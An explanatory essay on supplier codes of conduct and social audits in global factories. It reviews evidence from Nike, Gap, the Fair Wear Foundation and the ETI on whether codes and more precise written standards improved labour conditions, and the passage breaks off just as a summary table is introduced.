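# Supplier codes of conduct and the limits of precise written standards in global factories

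## What is a supplier code of conduct, and how is it meant to work?

A supplier code of conduct is a written list of the labour, safety and other standards that a buyer, the brand or retailer ordering the goods, requires its suppliers to meet. A supplier is the factory that makes the goods or the firm that runs the factory, and the buyer usually owns no share of it. Codes commonly set a minimum working age, cap weekly hours, and include rules on pay and fire exits. Clothing and footwear brands began writing them in the early 1990s. They check compliance through social audits, in which the buyer's own staff or a hired firm inspects a factory against the code. Researchers call this private regulation because companies and associations, rather than governments, set and police the standards. Labour conditions in global supply chains still depend heavily on private regulation, and no alternative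 has spread far, according to Re:Structure Lab's *Cooperation and Punishment in Private Regulation of Labor Standards*.

### Why brands wrote rules for factories they did not own

Nike is the best-known case of a company held responsible for factories it didn't own. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) traces its business to an idea Phil Knight had as a student in the early 1960s, which was to have low-cost Japanese firms make the shoes and undersell rivals that still manufactured in the United States and Germany. Nike ran plants in Maine and New Hampshire until the early 1980s, but by 1982 Korea and Taiwan supplied 86% of its athletic footwear. When costs rose there too, Nike urged its suppliers to open plants in Indonesia, China and Vietnam. By the mid-2000s, more than 600,000 people in 51 countries were making Nike goods, while Nike itself employed 24,291.

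No single government can regulate all of this kind of production. In *The Promise and Limits of Private Power* (2013), Locke retells how one pair of cross-trainers was made. Designers in Oregon sent specifications to Taiwan, engineers in South Korea took over the plans, and a Korean-owned factory near Jakarta assembled the shoe from Texan leather and foam made from Saudi petroleum. Rich countries' labour laws had covered manufacturing at home and, to some extent, their companies' foreign subsidiaries, but they did not apply to an independent supplier in Indonesia. The producing countries had their own labour laws, but some governments lacked the means to inspect factories, and others chose not to enforce the law because they feared higher costs would drive orders away. Locke calls private regulation a "second-best" solution to this problem.

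Brands adopted supplier codes under public pressure. In August 1992 the labour activist Ballinger (1992), in *The new free-trade heel*, wrote in *Harper's Magazine* about Sadisah, an Indonesian woman who worked on Nike shoes that Americans bought for upwards of $130 a pair. Nike's managers had at first responded to criticism by saying that these workers were not Nike employees, which was true but persuaded few people. In 1992 the company changed course and wrote a code that every supplier had to sign and post in the factory. A Nike statement reproduced in *The Nike Controversy*, a Stanford University web page, describes the code as the first in athletic footwear and names Levi Strauss as the only other company believed to have had one. Reports of child labour in Cambodia and Pakistan and of bad conditions in China and Vietnam followed through the decade, and Knight conceded in a 1998 speech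 that his product had become synonymous with "slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary abuse".

The early text was short. In an undated memorandum that accompanied the older code, the supplier certified seven things, four of them mainly promises to obey local law. Nike's *Code of Conduct* (1997) added some numbers: no worker under 14, no more than 60 hours a week, and one day off in seven. Ages, hours and fire exits are outcome standards, meaning conditions that an inspector can see or count. Codes also include process rights, which concern workers' power to act, such as joining a union or being free from discrimination. The 1997 code includes union rights and equal treatment in its opening statement of principles, but not among the eight specific standards that the supplier certified. Nike has since revised its code, most recently in 2025. The imbalance persists across companies. Ngo,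 in *Supplier codes of conduct show notable gap in environmental requirements*, found health and safety in 93% of the codes that S&P Global reviewed for 2024, and freedom of association in 60%.

### Company codes, shared codes and certificates

Nike's code is a company code, meaning the buyer writes it and decides who checks compliance. The obvious objection is that both the brand and an audit firm hoping for repeat business have reasons to overlook violations. Multi-stakeholder bodies, in which companies share control with outsiders, were created partly in response to this objection.

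The largest American example is the Fair Labor Association, which is governed jointly by companies, universities and civil society groups. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it had 58 participating companies with about 125 brands, 19 labour and civil society organisations and 135 universities. The association describes its core work as evaluating the brands' own programmes. It carried out 59 factory assessments that year, fewer than one for every two brands, so its visits can only spot-check what those programmes report. In the mid-2000s, its checks on Nike involved unannounced inspections at 5% of the company's suppliers each year. The association and the Fair Wear Foundation, a similar body, both commit to pay above the legal minimum wage, which many company codes do not.

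A factory can apply for certification under the *SA8000® Standard* of Social Accountability International (SAI), which dates from 1997, and an accredited outside firm audits it. SAI counts more than 5,000 certified facilities with 2.8 million workers, and it released a new version of the standard in January 2026. Part of the appeal is practical. Riles (2021) explains in *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?* that a factory with several customers must follow several codes, and that SAI invites brands to accept its certificate in place of their own audits.

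### One round of compliance

Gap Inc., the American clothing retailer, gave two management scholars, Amengual and Distelhorst, access to ten years of its records. Their paper, *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (2020), describes Gap's procedure in enough detail to follow a factory through it.

The supplier first agrees to the code. Gap's code requires suppliers to meet local law or the code's own standard, whichever is stricter. Buyers generally write this agreement into the commercial contract, so violating the code also breaches the contract, though it is up to the buyer to act. Some buyers screen factories before placing a first order. In 2004, only 57% of the factories that went through Nike's approval process passed.

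Once a year, inspectors audit the factory over one or two days. They check exits and ventilation, compare contracts and payroll records with the legal standards, and interview managers and between 5 and 50 workers. Gap sorts the violations they find into more than 700 categories, each with a severity level. It rates missing protective equipment as low severity and verbal abuse as the highest.

A factory starts with full marks and loses points for each violation, depending on how severe it is and whether it is repeated. The auditor enters the findings after leaving, and a computer calculates the score. The score determines the grade, which is green, yellow or red, with red meaning a fail. Factory managers are not allowed to lobby for a better grade. Nike used grades from A to D and left more to judgement, since a local compliance manager assigned the grade based on everything known about the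 factory.

The grade comes with a corrective action plan, which lists each violation, the steps to fix it and a deadline. Gap's staff help with the fixes, and might redraw evacuation routes or show managers how to reorganise production so that the work fits into legal hours. The next audit, normally a year later, shows whether the fixes worked. Gap still assesses all its first-tier suppliers (those it buys from directly) every year, according to Gap Inc.'s *Human Rights and Labor Issues*.

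Riles describes the threat of lost orders as the main incentive in the system. At Gap that threat was weak between 2010 and 2015, when a factory that failed its audit was about as likely to keep Gap's business as one that passed. A red grade led to closer monitoring and more help. In mid-2016, under new managers and with the 2013 Rana Plaza factory collapse still in mind, Gap began having its sourcing staff, who place the orders, tell failing factories to pass the next audit or risk losing the business. An informal "two strikes" rule gave most of them one more chance.

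### The theory: information as pressure

Locke and colleagues describe audits as a source of information that consumer groups can use to press brands, and brands can use to press their suppliers. Factories are meant to improve because of this pressure, since auditors themselves have no power to fine anyone or shut a building. Sarosh Kuruvilla, Ning Li and Lowell Jackson divide the usual model into a code, an audit, and incentives that tie future orders to the audit record (chapter in *Decent work in a globalized economy*, edited by Delautre, Echeverría Manrique and Fenwick, 2021).

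A supplier code of conduct depends on three conditions. First, the factory has to need the buyer's business enough that losing it would hurt. A factory with many customers can ignore one of them, and sometimes the buyer depends on the factory instead. Kuruvilla, Li and Jackson put Apple's reliance on the manufacturer Foxconn at 80% for its most popular products. Second, the audit has to be accurate. Third, the buyer has to want compliance more than it wants low prices and fast delivery. In *Virtue out of necessity?* (2009), a study of a large clothing company, Locke, Amengual and Akshay Mangla concluded that the model rests on mistaken assumptions about both the power of multinationals and the role of audit information.

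Consumer pressure looks weaker still. Shoppers cannot press a brand about a factory it does not name, and only 24% of the roughly 100 companies in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* disclose the names and locations of their significant suppliers.

Some critics reject the theory, arguing that codes exist to limit brands' legal liability and protect their reputations, and that private audits crowd out unions and government inspectors. Defenders answer that many of the governments involved did little inspection before private audits began, and that private monitoring can strengthen public enforcement under some conditions.

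### How far codes have spread, and what decoupling means

The World Bank estimated in 2003 that more than 1,000 corporate codes existed. A survey by the accounting firm KPMG, cited by Amengual and Distelhorst, found that over 90% of the world's 250 largest companies had a supplier code by 2008. Later figures are lower, but they cover many more companies, so they don't show a decline. Ngo found that 51% of up to 10,042 public companies disclosed a supplier code in 2024, up from 45% a year earlier. The OECD's *How are companies implementing due diligence for responsible business conduct?* (2026) reports that almost half of the 2,000 most influential companies have one.

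Companies report setting standards for suppliers more often than they report checking whether suppliers meet them. Among the 10,000 largest listed companies, the OECD found that 48% report choosing suppliers on human rights criteria, while 18% report evaluating the risk that a supplier fails to meet social criteria. In a separate group of about 450 large companies, almost 70% audit at least some of their direct suppliers, but only around 30% audit any of those suppliers' own suppliers. These figures are based on what companies disclose, so unreported work may explain part of the gap.

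Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for adopting a formal policy while leaving daily practice unchanged. The idea goes back to a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan. An organisation under outside pressure adopts a rule because having the rule makes it look legitimate. In the food industry, for example, most of 45 large companies had published commitments and supplier codes, yet they averaged 15 points out of 100 for their efforts against forced labour, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Agri-food companies' business practices exacerbate vulnerability of millions of workers* (2026).

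Kuruvilla, Li and Jackson add a less familiar type, practice-outcomes decoupling, in which the company is sincere, or at least spends money on enforcing its code. It hires staff, runs audits and follows up for twenty years, but workers' conditions still do not improve much. They put Nike and Gap in this group. Hypocrisy does not explain such cases, so one has to look for the causes inside the factory.

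### Cannot, or will not

Suppose an auditor finds people working 75 hours a week in a factory whose manager signed a 60-hour limit. The manager may not know how to plan production so that orders leave on time without overtime, or may know how but have worked out that a second shift costs more than a bad grade. The audit report would look the same in either case. Amengual and Distelhorst trace these two explanations to an old argument about how governments should regulate firms.

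On the "cannot" reading, violations come from "ignorance, incompetence, inattention, and internal conflict", a phrase from the regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. The factory lacks the skills, systems, staff, time or money to do what the code requires. The remedy is capacity building, in which the buyer acts more as a consultant than as a police officer, sharing know-how and being patient while the factory changes. People who hold this view tend to distrust threats, because they think a supplier who fears losing the contract will not tell the buyer what is going wrong.

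In the "will not" explanation, the manager is what Robert Kagan and John Scholz called an "amoral calculator", who correctly judges that complying would cost more than violating. As in the economics of crime, the factory complies only if compliance costs less than the expected penalty, which is the chance that the buyer catches the violation multiplied by what the factory then loses. If the buyer never withdraws an order, that loss is close to zero, and better detection won't change the factory's decision. The remedy is a penalty that the factory believes the buyer will impose.

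Buyers' own purchasing practices (their prices, deadlines and late changes to orders) blur the distinction between suppliers that will not comply and suppliers that cannot. Nike determined that the way it bought shoes and clothes had led to overtime violations in its suppliers' factories. A squeezed price makes compliance more expensive, so a supplier may choose not to comply, while an impossible deadline makes compliance unachievable even with training. In the World Benchmarking Alliance's group, 87% of companies write human rights into supplier contracts and 39% commit to responsible purchasing.

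The wording of the code plays a limited part in either reading. Clearer text helps a manager who did not understand the rule, and it helps a buyer prove a violation it already intends to punish. If factories lack capacity, help should raise compliance even without a threat. If they are calculating whether compliance benefits them, help alone should leave violations roughly where they were until they risk losing orders. Both could be true of the same factory. Amengual and Distelhorst suggest the two might combine, because a manager who could lose the contract has a reason to take the consultant's advice seriously.

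## Did factories improve under codes and audits?

The first large body of evidence comes from Nike. In the mid-2000s the company let Locke and colleagues study its audit records, which covered more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005. Most earlier researchers had looked at only a handful of factories. Nike was also making a serious effort by then, with 90 compliance staff in 21 countries and millions of dollars spent. If codes and audits achieved little for a brand under that much public pressure, they would probably achieve even less for brands that cared less.

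### What Nike's staff measured

Nike ran several kinds of inspection side by side. Production staff did a basic check of safety and labour conditions once or twice a year, which took about a day. The more thorough Management Audit, or M-Audit, which Nike launched in the summer of 2002, took about 48 hours spread over several days. It covered more than 80 items on hiring, the treatment of workers, communication between workers and managers, and pay. The items' weights added up to 100, so a score of 100 meant full compliance with Nike's code. Nike used its own compliance specialists because scandals over hired auditors in the late 1990s had made it wary of outsiders. The specialists announced their visits beforehand.

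Local managers had been assigning the A to D grades since June 2001. The grades were a looser measure that drew on the M-Audit, the basic checks and the Fair Labor Association's visits. Locke and colleagues used the M-Audit scores and the grades. They left out the basic checks because their quality was uneven, and the Fair Labor Association's audits because there were too few.

### One code, and scores from 20 to 90

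Across 575 factories, the average score on a first M-Audit was 65%, with the worst factories scoring about 20% and the best about 90%. Locke and colleagues describe the average as imperfect but not terrible, which is fair, but a single weighted percentage doesn't show what kinds of problems a factory has. Two factories can both score 65% when one has poor paperwork and the other has abusive supervisors.

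Average scores differed little by product, at 68% for shoe factories, 66% for clothing factories and 64% for equipment factories. They differed more by region, at 77% in the Americas, 71% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 61% in North Asia (which for Nike included China and Vietnam) and 58% in South Asia (which included India and Indonesia). Scores also varied more within the two Asian regions than elsewhere.

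All of these factories had signed the same code, so its wording cannot explain the 70-point gap between them. An unclear rule might still have lowered every factory's score a little, but Nike's data can't show whether it did, because no group of suppliers had a differently worded code.

### Scores rose while grades fell

Nike had given 117 of the factories a second M-Audit. They averaged 70% on it, about six points more than the 64% they had averaged on their first. This is a fairer comparison than with the 65% average for all first audits, because it covers the same factories. Five factories had a third audit and averaged 82%, but five are too few to tell us much.

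Nike's grades for its supplier factories fell more often than they rose. Locke and colleagues compared the first and latest grades on record for 763 factories and found that 42% had the same grade, 36% had a lower one and 22% had a higher one. Most of the declines were by a single grade, but 94 factories dropped two or three grades, while only 49 rose by that much. If an A counts as 4 and a D as 1, the average factory lost about a fifth of a grade. An unchanged grade isn't always a bad sign, since about half of all the grades Nike gave were Bs and a factory with an A can't go any higher.

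Nike's own staff assessed the same supply base in overlapping years, and one of their measures improved while the other got worse. Locke and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which came up in their interviews with Nike's compliance staff. The first is that the measures capture different things. The M-Audit relies on documents and company records, while the grade is closer to a judgement of how seriously the factory's managers take labour conditions. The second is that suppliers were learning to score well on the M-Audit, by preparing their files better and perhaps coaching their workers, and that the local staff who assigned the grades were not fooled. If the second explanation is right, the grades are the better guide to conditions in the factories.

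A third possibility is that Nike had started inspecting more thoroughly, so a factory could have gone from a B to a C even if its conditions hadn't changed. On the same four-point scale, the average grade was 2.99 in 2001 and 2.95 in 2002. It then dropped to 2.55 in 2003, the first full year of the M-Audit, and hardly moved in 2004. If conditions had been steadily worsening, one would expect grades to fall over several years, not suddenly after Nike introduced a much more thorough inspection. In Nike's *Corporate Responsibility Report* (2004), the company's two brand presidents wrote that monitoring now gave them "a more accurate picture" of where the problems were. Compliance staff also told Locke and colleagues that Nike had become more demanding.

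The yearly averages can't prove this either, because Nike graded a different mix of factories each year and may have increasingly focused on bad ones. The grades could fit either the pessimistic reading or the more favorable one.

### Which factories got a second audit

One problem with the six-point gain on the M-Audit is that Nike did not pick the 117 re-audited factories at random. Senior compliance managers said they concentrated on high-risk factories and on suppliers they hoped to keep for the long term. Locke and colleagues found that the re-audited factories had started from almost the same average score as the others (64% against 65%), which is reassuring. But "strategic partners", Nike's name for its closest suppliers, were much more likely to get a second audit, as were factories that devoted more of their capacity to Nike and factories in countries with weaker legal systems.

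They conclude that these biases roughly cancel out, since strategic partners tend to score well and the other two groups tend to score badly. That reasoning works for the level of the scores, but the claim at issue is about how much the scores changed. A strategic partner gets more of Nike's attention and has more business to lose, so it may well improve faster than an ordinary supplier. A factory that Nike revisits because it looks risky has more room to improve. Both effects would raise the measured gain, so a typical supplier probably improved by less than six points.

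The gain at the factories that Nike audited twice is harder to credit to auditing because first-time scores rose by nearly as much. Factories that had their first M-Audit in 2004 averaged 67%, compared with 64% for those that had it in 2002. After Locke and colleagues allowed for size, product, ties to Nike and the country's legal system, the difference was 5.6 points, although the estimate is imprecise. Factories may have heard what the auditors looked for, Nike may have been choosing better suppliers, or conditions may have been improving generally.

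### What went with better scores

If the code and the audit were the same everywhere, something else must explain why one factory scored 40 and another 85. In their 2006 working paper, Locke and colleagues used regression, which estimates how the score changes with one factor while holding others fixed. They included only each factory's first audit so that repeated monitoring would not affect the results.

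Factories scored better in countries with a stronger rule of law. The index used to measure this ranks countries by how far people trust and follow the rules, including how well the courts work and how enforceable contracts are. The index alone accounted for 9% of the variation in scores, and factories in a country ten places higher on its 100-point ranking scored about two points better. Controlling for region shrank this difference by about a third.

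Factories that Nike's staff visited more often also scored higher, by about half a point for each additional visit. The average factory had between five and six visits. The relationship held when Locke and colleagues left out visits by compliance staff. More policing can't explain this, because the remaining visitors were there about production, quality and orders. The researchers learned in interviews that some suppliers were working with these visitors on quality programmes and on lean manufacturing, which organises production to cut waste and delay. A factory that can schedule its work properly needs less overtime. Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke later studied Nike's lean programme in *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* and associated it with a 15-point drop in noncompliance, mainly over pay and hours.

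Some other results fit poorly with the idea that a buyer has more leverage over a supplier that depends on it. Factories that gave more of their capacity to Nike scored lower, with an estimated gap of about nine points between a factory making only Nike goods and one making almost none. Factories that had supplied Nike for longer also did slightly worse. Locke and colleagues suggest that brands sharing a factory exchange information and press for the same improvements, and that newer suppliers had passed a stricter entry test. Nike may also have tolerated more from factories it could not easily replace.

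All of these are correlations. Each factory contributes one score, so the analysis compares different factories at roughly the same stage and doesn't track changes in any of them. Nike's staff decided which factories to visit, and if they preferred well-run ones, visits and high scores would go together even if the visits achieved nothing. Countries with good courts also tend to be richer and have more experienced managers. The factors in the main model explained only 22% of the variation, or 37% once it included region, so most of the difference between good and bad Nike suppliers had causes that the study did not measure. Locke and colleagues acknowledge that the causal links need more work. In the 2007 journal version, they concluded that monitoring alone had produced "only limited results".

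### When a good audit score predicts nothing

The Nike study assumes that higher scores mean at least roughly better conditions. *Field opacity and practice-outcome decoupling* (Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to doubt this. It uses data from a global clothing supplier and a global home products retailer to examine Chinese factories' violations on wages, hours, overtime pay and social security contributions. Factories with better scores on the buyer's audits did not have fewer of these violations. Neither did factories that sold the buyer a larger share of their output or had supplied it for longer.

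If the score doesn't predict whether a factory pays overtime properly, a rise in the average score, such as Nike's from 64 to 70, may mean very little for workers. That is a bigger problem for codes than a flat trend.

Kuruvilla and colleagues found better compliance in factories that were larger, more remote, or had foreign owners or investors, and for workers who were male, older or had been in the job longer. These findings only partly match those of the Nike study, where larger factories scored worse and foreign ownership made no difference. Both studies found that a closer commercial tie, measured by the buyer's share of output or the length of the relationship, did not bring better compliance.

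Kuruvilla and colleagues blame opacity for practice-outcomes decoupling, in which sincere enforcement does little for workers. Opacity here means that buyers have trouble seeing what happens in distant factories and knowing which of their own measures would change it. A brand can therefore audit for years without learning that the audits aren't working. The evidence comes from two companies' suppliers in one country, so it can't show how common the problem is, but nothing about the companies suggests they were unusual.

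### Later studies found some improvement

Nike's records stop in 2005, when the M-Audit was three years old, and codes may need longer than that to improve factories. *Do Codes of Conduct Improve Worker Rights in Supply Chains?*, by Egels-Zandén and Lindholm, is the most careful before-and-after study since then. It draws on every audit that the Fair Wear Foundation carried out between 2004 and 2012. Labour unions and campaign groups hold half the seats on the foundation's board, and its audits are among the most rigorous in the clothing industry. Three local specialists spend a combined average of nine and a half working days on each factory, and they interview workers off-site before visiting it.

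The foundation had audited 43 factories more than once, with an average of 26 months between the first and second visits. Auditors listed 22.1 problems per factory the first time and 18.8 the second, a fall of 15%. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm also scored each factory for severity on a scale from 0 (fully compliant) to 24, and the average improved from 12.3 to 10.6. Both changes are statistically significant. When the researchers counted only serious violations, the improvement was 7%.

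Factories clearly improved on child labour and on employment contracts, which more workers had by the second visit. Working hours did not improve at all. No other area showed a statistically reliable change, although a modest improvement would be easy to miss with 43 factories.

The total moved so little because improvements at some factories were largely offset by new violations at others. Depending on the area, between 21% and 76% of the factories that had been breaking the code did better by the second audit. But in every area roughly a tenth or more of the factories got worse, including some that had been complying. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm call the result an "illusion of improvement". An auditor who returns to a factory sees that managers have dealt with much of the previous list and concludes that the system works. The auditor then treats new violations as a reason for another audit.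 This evidence suggests that codes can get a violation fixed but often fail to keep it fixed, and that the reason has more to do with how the factory runs from day to day than with whether its managers understood the rule.

This evidence also has limits. The foundation visits some factories at random, but others because a worker has complained or a member company has asked for an audit. A factory inspected after a complaint may be doing unusually badly at the time, in which case it would probably improve somewhat anyway. The brands that join such a strict scheme are also likely to be more committed than most, which makes a 15% improvement look rather modest.

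Egels-Zandén studied nine Chinese factories that supplied three Swedish toy retailers. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm report that in 2004 none of the nine complied with the retailers' codes, and two-thirds violated all but one of the standards examined. When Egels-Zandén returned in 2009, there was real improvement. *Navigating corporate responsibility in global supply chains using codes of conduct* (Vandenbroucke, 2025), a review of the research, lists the explanations given for the improvement: more audits and closer surveillance by the buyers, more trusting relationships, and outside factors.

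Nine factories is a tiny sample, but the evidence has one big advantage over Nike's. Egels-Zandén held more than 100 interviews with workers, unannounced, outside the factories and after working hours, so better paperwork could not have produced the change. Anyone who had stopped looking in 2004 would have concluded that the codes had failed. But outside factors may be an important part of the explanation, because much else was changing in Chinese industry in those five years.

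### Thirty-three studies

Vandenbroucke searched for every English-language, peer-reviewed study that measured whether codes change conditions at suppliers. The search turned up 1,953 papers, of which 33 met the criteria. Ten of these found no improvement or only a marginal one, while five found codes effective overall. Most of the rest found uneven effects, or effects only under certain conditions. Eight found a benefit for health and safety in particular. In Vandenbroucke's tally by type of right, no study showed a gain in freedom of association, and two found that codes had made some conditions worse.

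The five favourable studies look weaker when examined individually. One, the Fair Wear study, describes the improvement it found as marginal, as does another part of Vandenbroucke's review. A second examined Hewlett-Packard's suppliers, and the review elsewhere describes its result as uneven. A third relies on the 2016 sustainability reports of four clothing companies, in which the brands assessed their own performance. The other two are the second toy factory study and a study of Mattel, the American toymaker. Conditions at Mattel improved sharply at first, partly because the company shared the cost of compliance with its suppliers, but after three years its commitment began to fade, as it was spending far more than its competitors.

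The unfavourable count is not entirely reliable either. Two of the pessimistic papers use the same 34 interviews at a single Reebok supplier in China, and another two use the same set of Fair Wear audits, so the 33 papers amount to fewer than 33 separate tests. Sixteen of them also rely on audit reports, whose accuracy is in doubt. Even so, the papers give little reason to think that codes and audits have transformed factory work. The most commonly reported benefit is in health and safety, which an inspector can see.

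### How limited is "limited"?

Researchers often describe the improvement as "limited" or "marginal". The Nike factories that had two M-Audits started 36 points short of full compliance and gained six, about a sixth of the gap. The Fair Wear factories fixed 15% of their recorded problems. The two figures are close, even though the companies, the auditors and most of the years differ. If the Fair Wear pace never slowed, an average factory would need another 12 years to fix the problems remaining after its second audit. Nike's grades, the least favourable of the three measures, show no progress.

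These figures don't estimate what codes and audits achieved. Vandenbroucke separates compliance, meaning that a factory meets the standard, from effectiveness, meaning that the code is the reason. A factory may pay the minimum wage because a government inspector insists on it. Another may still break the 60-hour limit, but by much less than it would have without a code. Telling these cases apart requires data on similar factories that had no code, which neither Nike's records nor the Fair Wear Foundation's include.

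A before-and-after study can overstate or understate a code's effect. If wages and safety were rising across a country anyway, the study would attribute that general trend to the code. But Egels-Zandén and Lindholm point out that clothing factories were also facing lower prices, shorter deadlines and looser employment arrangements. If those pressures were making conditions worse, a code that only kept conditions steady was doing some good, but the figures would show no improvement.

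Some of the effect may also come before anyone starts measuring. Nike's approval process turned many factories away, and a factory that wants the business has good reason to improve conditions before its first audit. Before-and-after studies miss this, which might explain why studies find that factories exposed to codes tend to comply better than others yet improve little once they are being audited. In Cambodia, for example, Chikako Oka used audits run by the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, and found better compliance among the suppliers of brands with reputations to protect. But such brands may simply choose better factories.

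The most direct comparison in Vandenbroucke's collection is a study by Tim Bartley and Egels-Zandén of 192 factories in Indonesia, some under a code and some not. Factories under a code had better health and safety, but codes had no apparent effect on wages or union rights. It is unclear whether the codes caused the difference in health and safety. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm suggest settling the question by following audited and unaudited factories over time, starting before the first audit. In 2020, Amengual and Distelhorst wrote that researchers still had only "a limited understanding" of whether buyers' standard practices cause suppliers to improve.

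The best recent study, *Public Disclosure of Supplier Labor Standards* (Li, Kuruvilla and colleagues, 2025), has a comparison group, but it measures the effect of publishing violations rather than the effect of codes and audits. It analysed 5,330 factory assessments from 2015 to 2020 by Better Work, an ILO programme that inspects clothing factories and, in five countries, publishes each factory's violations of selected standards. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among factories affected by a policy with the change among unaffected factories over the same period, to remove trends common to both. Publication improved compliance with both the published standards and those that stayed unpublished.

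That second effect exposes a flaw in earlier research on disclosure, which used the unpublished standards as the comparison group. If compliance with those standards also improves, the comparison understates the effect of publication. But Better Work was already inspecting both groups of factories that Li and colleagues compared, so their result measures what publicity adds to an inspection, and the effect of the inspection itself is still unknown.

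## How detailed did the standards become, and did precision help?

Nike's 1997 code held its suppliers to eight specific standards. The 2025 code comes with a companion volume, *Code Leadership Standards* (2025), and a factory must implement both to do business with Nike. The volume's Korean edition has 52 numbered standards, and its glossary starts on page 167. Part of this growth is in precision. A standard is precise if it says what a factory must do exactly enough that two readers would agree on whether the factory had done it.

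### From principles to checklists

An earlier Nike code required contractors to have "systems to detect, avoid and respond to potential risks" to health and safety. Two inspectors could visit the same workshop and disagree about whether it had such systems. The 2025 volume gives four pages to medical services and first aid alone. Its last eight standards, which run from forced labour and minimum age to pay and regular employment, take up 32 pages, including six on union rights and three on overtime. Six pages can still be vague, but if Nike's suppliers do worse on union rights than on overtime, a lack of written detail is unlikely to be the reason.

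Codes have also grown by adding subjects, which doesn't necessarily make them more precise. In 2025, Nike broadened its code with rules on protecting workers' data and made it more precise by clarifying which languages a factory must use. *Why Do Supplier Codes of Conduct Fail to Improve Supply Chains?* (van Hoek, 2026) summarises a study of supplier codes from 1999 to 2024, which found that the codes covered more and more subjects but remained largely legalistic lists of banned practices.

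Buyers had sensible reasons to want more exact rules. According to ECDPM's *Supply Chains and the Private Governance of Labour Rights*, a checklist lets a company turn conditions into numbers and compare factories. Critics reply that auditors with a checklist fall into a routine, work too quickly and miss important things. Locke and colleagues note that while some auditors were experienced professionals, others were recent graduates whose main qualification was a foreign language or a passion for labour rights. A recent graduate can measure the height of a fire extinguisher but may struggle to judge whether a factory's fire precautions are adequate.

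### When exact rules collide

Locke and colleagues found in their interviews that many codes came with guides specifying details such as the exact position of fire extinguishers or the ratio of toilets to workers. The guides conflicted, so suppliers moved the extinguishers depending on whose auditor was coming, which did not make workers any safer.

Precision itself creates conflicts between codes. Suppose one brand wants fire extinguishers mounted at 1.0 metre and another wants them at 1.2. If both had written "within easy reach", one bracket would have satisfied both. A detailed rule helps when a factory has one customer or when its customers share the rule. When each customer writes its own, every added detail is another chance for conflict. Locke and colleagues describe the same problem with rules on involving workers in decisions, where codes called for different arrangements and factories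 ended up running duplicate systems. Suppliers complained of "monitoring fatigue" from repeated audits and of "compliance limbo" between codes that contradicted each other.

The best evidence on how suppliers experienced these codes comes from the Ethical Trading Initiative (ETI), an alliance of companies, trade unions and non-governmental organisations whose member companies commit to a common Base Code of nine principles. The Institute of Development Studies' *Report on the ETI Impact Assessment 2006* (2006) found that suppliers in India each faced up to 30 different codes. Suppliers in Britain, India and Vietnam complained about the cost and confusion of multiple audits, and some could not say which buyer's code had led to which change. One South African fruit supplier did not know it had received a code, though the researchers found it in a filing cabinet.

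The same researchers found that change came more easily when several buyers showed an interest in labour conditions, because suppliers then saw the demand as coming from a whole market. British food retailers, for example, took a common position on "gangmasters", the contractors who supply temporary farm labour. All four British sites in the study cut the number of labour contractors they used and began checking that the rest obeyed the law. The problem was therefore not simply that factories had too many customers with standards. In their summary of the findings, *The ETI code of labour practice*, Barrientos and Smith (2006) urged member companies to use the Base Code itself instead of their own versions.

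Schleper and Busse make a similar case against a "cascade of codes" in *Toward a standardized supplier code of ethics*. Some companies have converged on a shared code. In *Do companies walk the talk?*, Vandenbroucke, Pluut, Erkens and colleagues (2024) counted more than 80 companies in their database that had adopted the code of the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry body.

### How Gap turns 700 kinds of fault into one grade

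In 2015 Gap changed the formula that reduces its 700-odd categories of violation to a single score, as Amengual and Distelhorst describe. The new formula has four levels of severity, from "low" to "highest", instead of two, and no longer gives factories extra points for certificates such as SA8000. Gap also changed the extra deductions for faults that earlier audits had already found. The definitions of the violations stayed mostly the same.

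The same subject can appear at more than one severity level. Auditors found low-severity problems with exit routes in 43% of audits and highest-severity ones in 5%. From 2015 to 2019, a typical factory had ten low-severity violations, two medium, one high and none at the highest level.

A formula this detailed has the advantage of being very hard to manipulate. Factory managers cannot know, for example, which payroll records the auditor will pull. Amengual and Distelhorst checked whether scores bunched just above the pass mark, as they would if managers could do the minimum needed to pass, and found no sign of it.

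The weakness is in adding up the points. In this invented example, each factory starts with 100 points and needs 75 to pass. It loses 1 point for a low-severity fault, or 2 if the auditor also found it last year, and 20 for a blocked emergency exit.

| | Factory A | Factory B |
|---|---|---|
| New low-severity faults | 12 (minus 12) | 4 (minus 4) |
| Repeated low-severity faults | 6 (minus 12) | none |
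| Blocked emergency exit | none | 1 (minus 20) |
| Score | 76 | 76 |

Both factories pass with 76. Factory A's faults are things like missing gloves and faded labels on first-aid boxes, while people could die in Factory B if there were a fire. If the auditor noticed two more faded labels, Factory A would fail and Factory B would still pass.

A buyer could fix this case by assigning 30 points to a blocked exit, or by failing any factory that has one. But even with 700 exact definitions, someone would still have to decide how many missing gloves are as bad as a blocked exit or a month of unpaid overtime.

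Gap's real weights seem to have worked better here than the invented ones. Factories that failed after mid-2016 had an average of 13.5 low-severity violations, about a fifth more than the average of 11.2 across all audits from 2015 to 2019. They had an average of 0.8 violations of the highest severity, against 0.3 across all audits. Proportionally, then, the failing factories differed much more in serious violations than in trivial ones. But an average below one means that some factories failed without any violation of the highest severity.

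The number of faults in an audit also depends on how the auditor counts them. In 288 Fair Wear Foundation audit reports on 229 factories, Egels-Zandén and Lindholm noticed that some auditors listed each minor problem while others grouped them under a few headings, so the same factory could get a long list or a short one. This makes the raw count unreliable. Even on the researchers' severity scale, the health and safety mark depends on the number of remarks, so eleven small faults produce a worse mark than one blocked exit.

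### Which standards improved

If precision helps, factories should improve more on the precise items in a code than on the vague ones. Comparing items within the same code gives the most direct evidence, and the ETI study is the usual starting point.

The Institute of Development Studies traced the codes of 11 member companies to 25 farms, packhouses and factories in India, Vietnam, South Africa, Costa Rica and Britain. Its researchers interviewed managers, and 418 workers at 23 of the sites. They asked what had changed since the code was introduced, what had caused the change, and whether it was for the better.

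Barrientos and Smith concluded that codes had improved outcome standards, such as safety and hours, but had done little for process rights, such as union membership and equal treatment. The table below lists the ETI results alongside three other features of each standard. Those three columns are rough judgements, not findings of the study.

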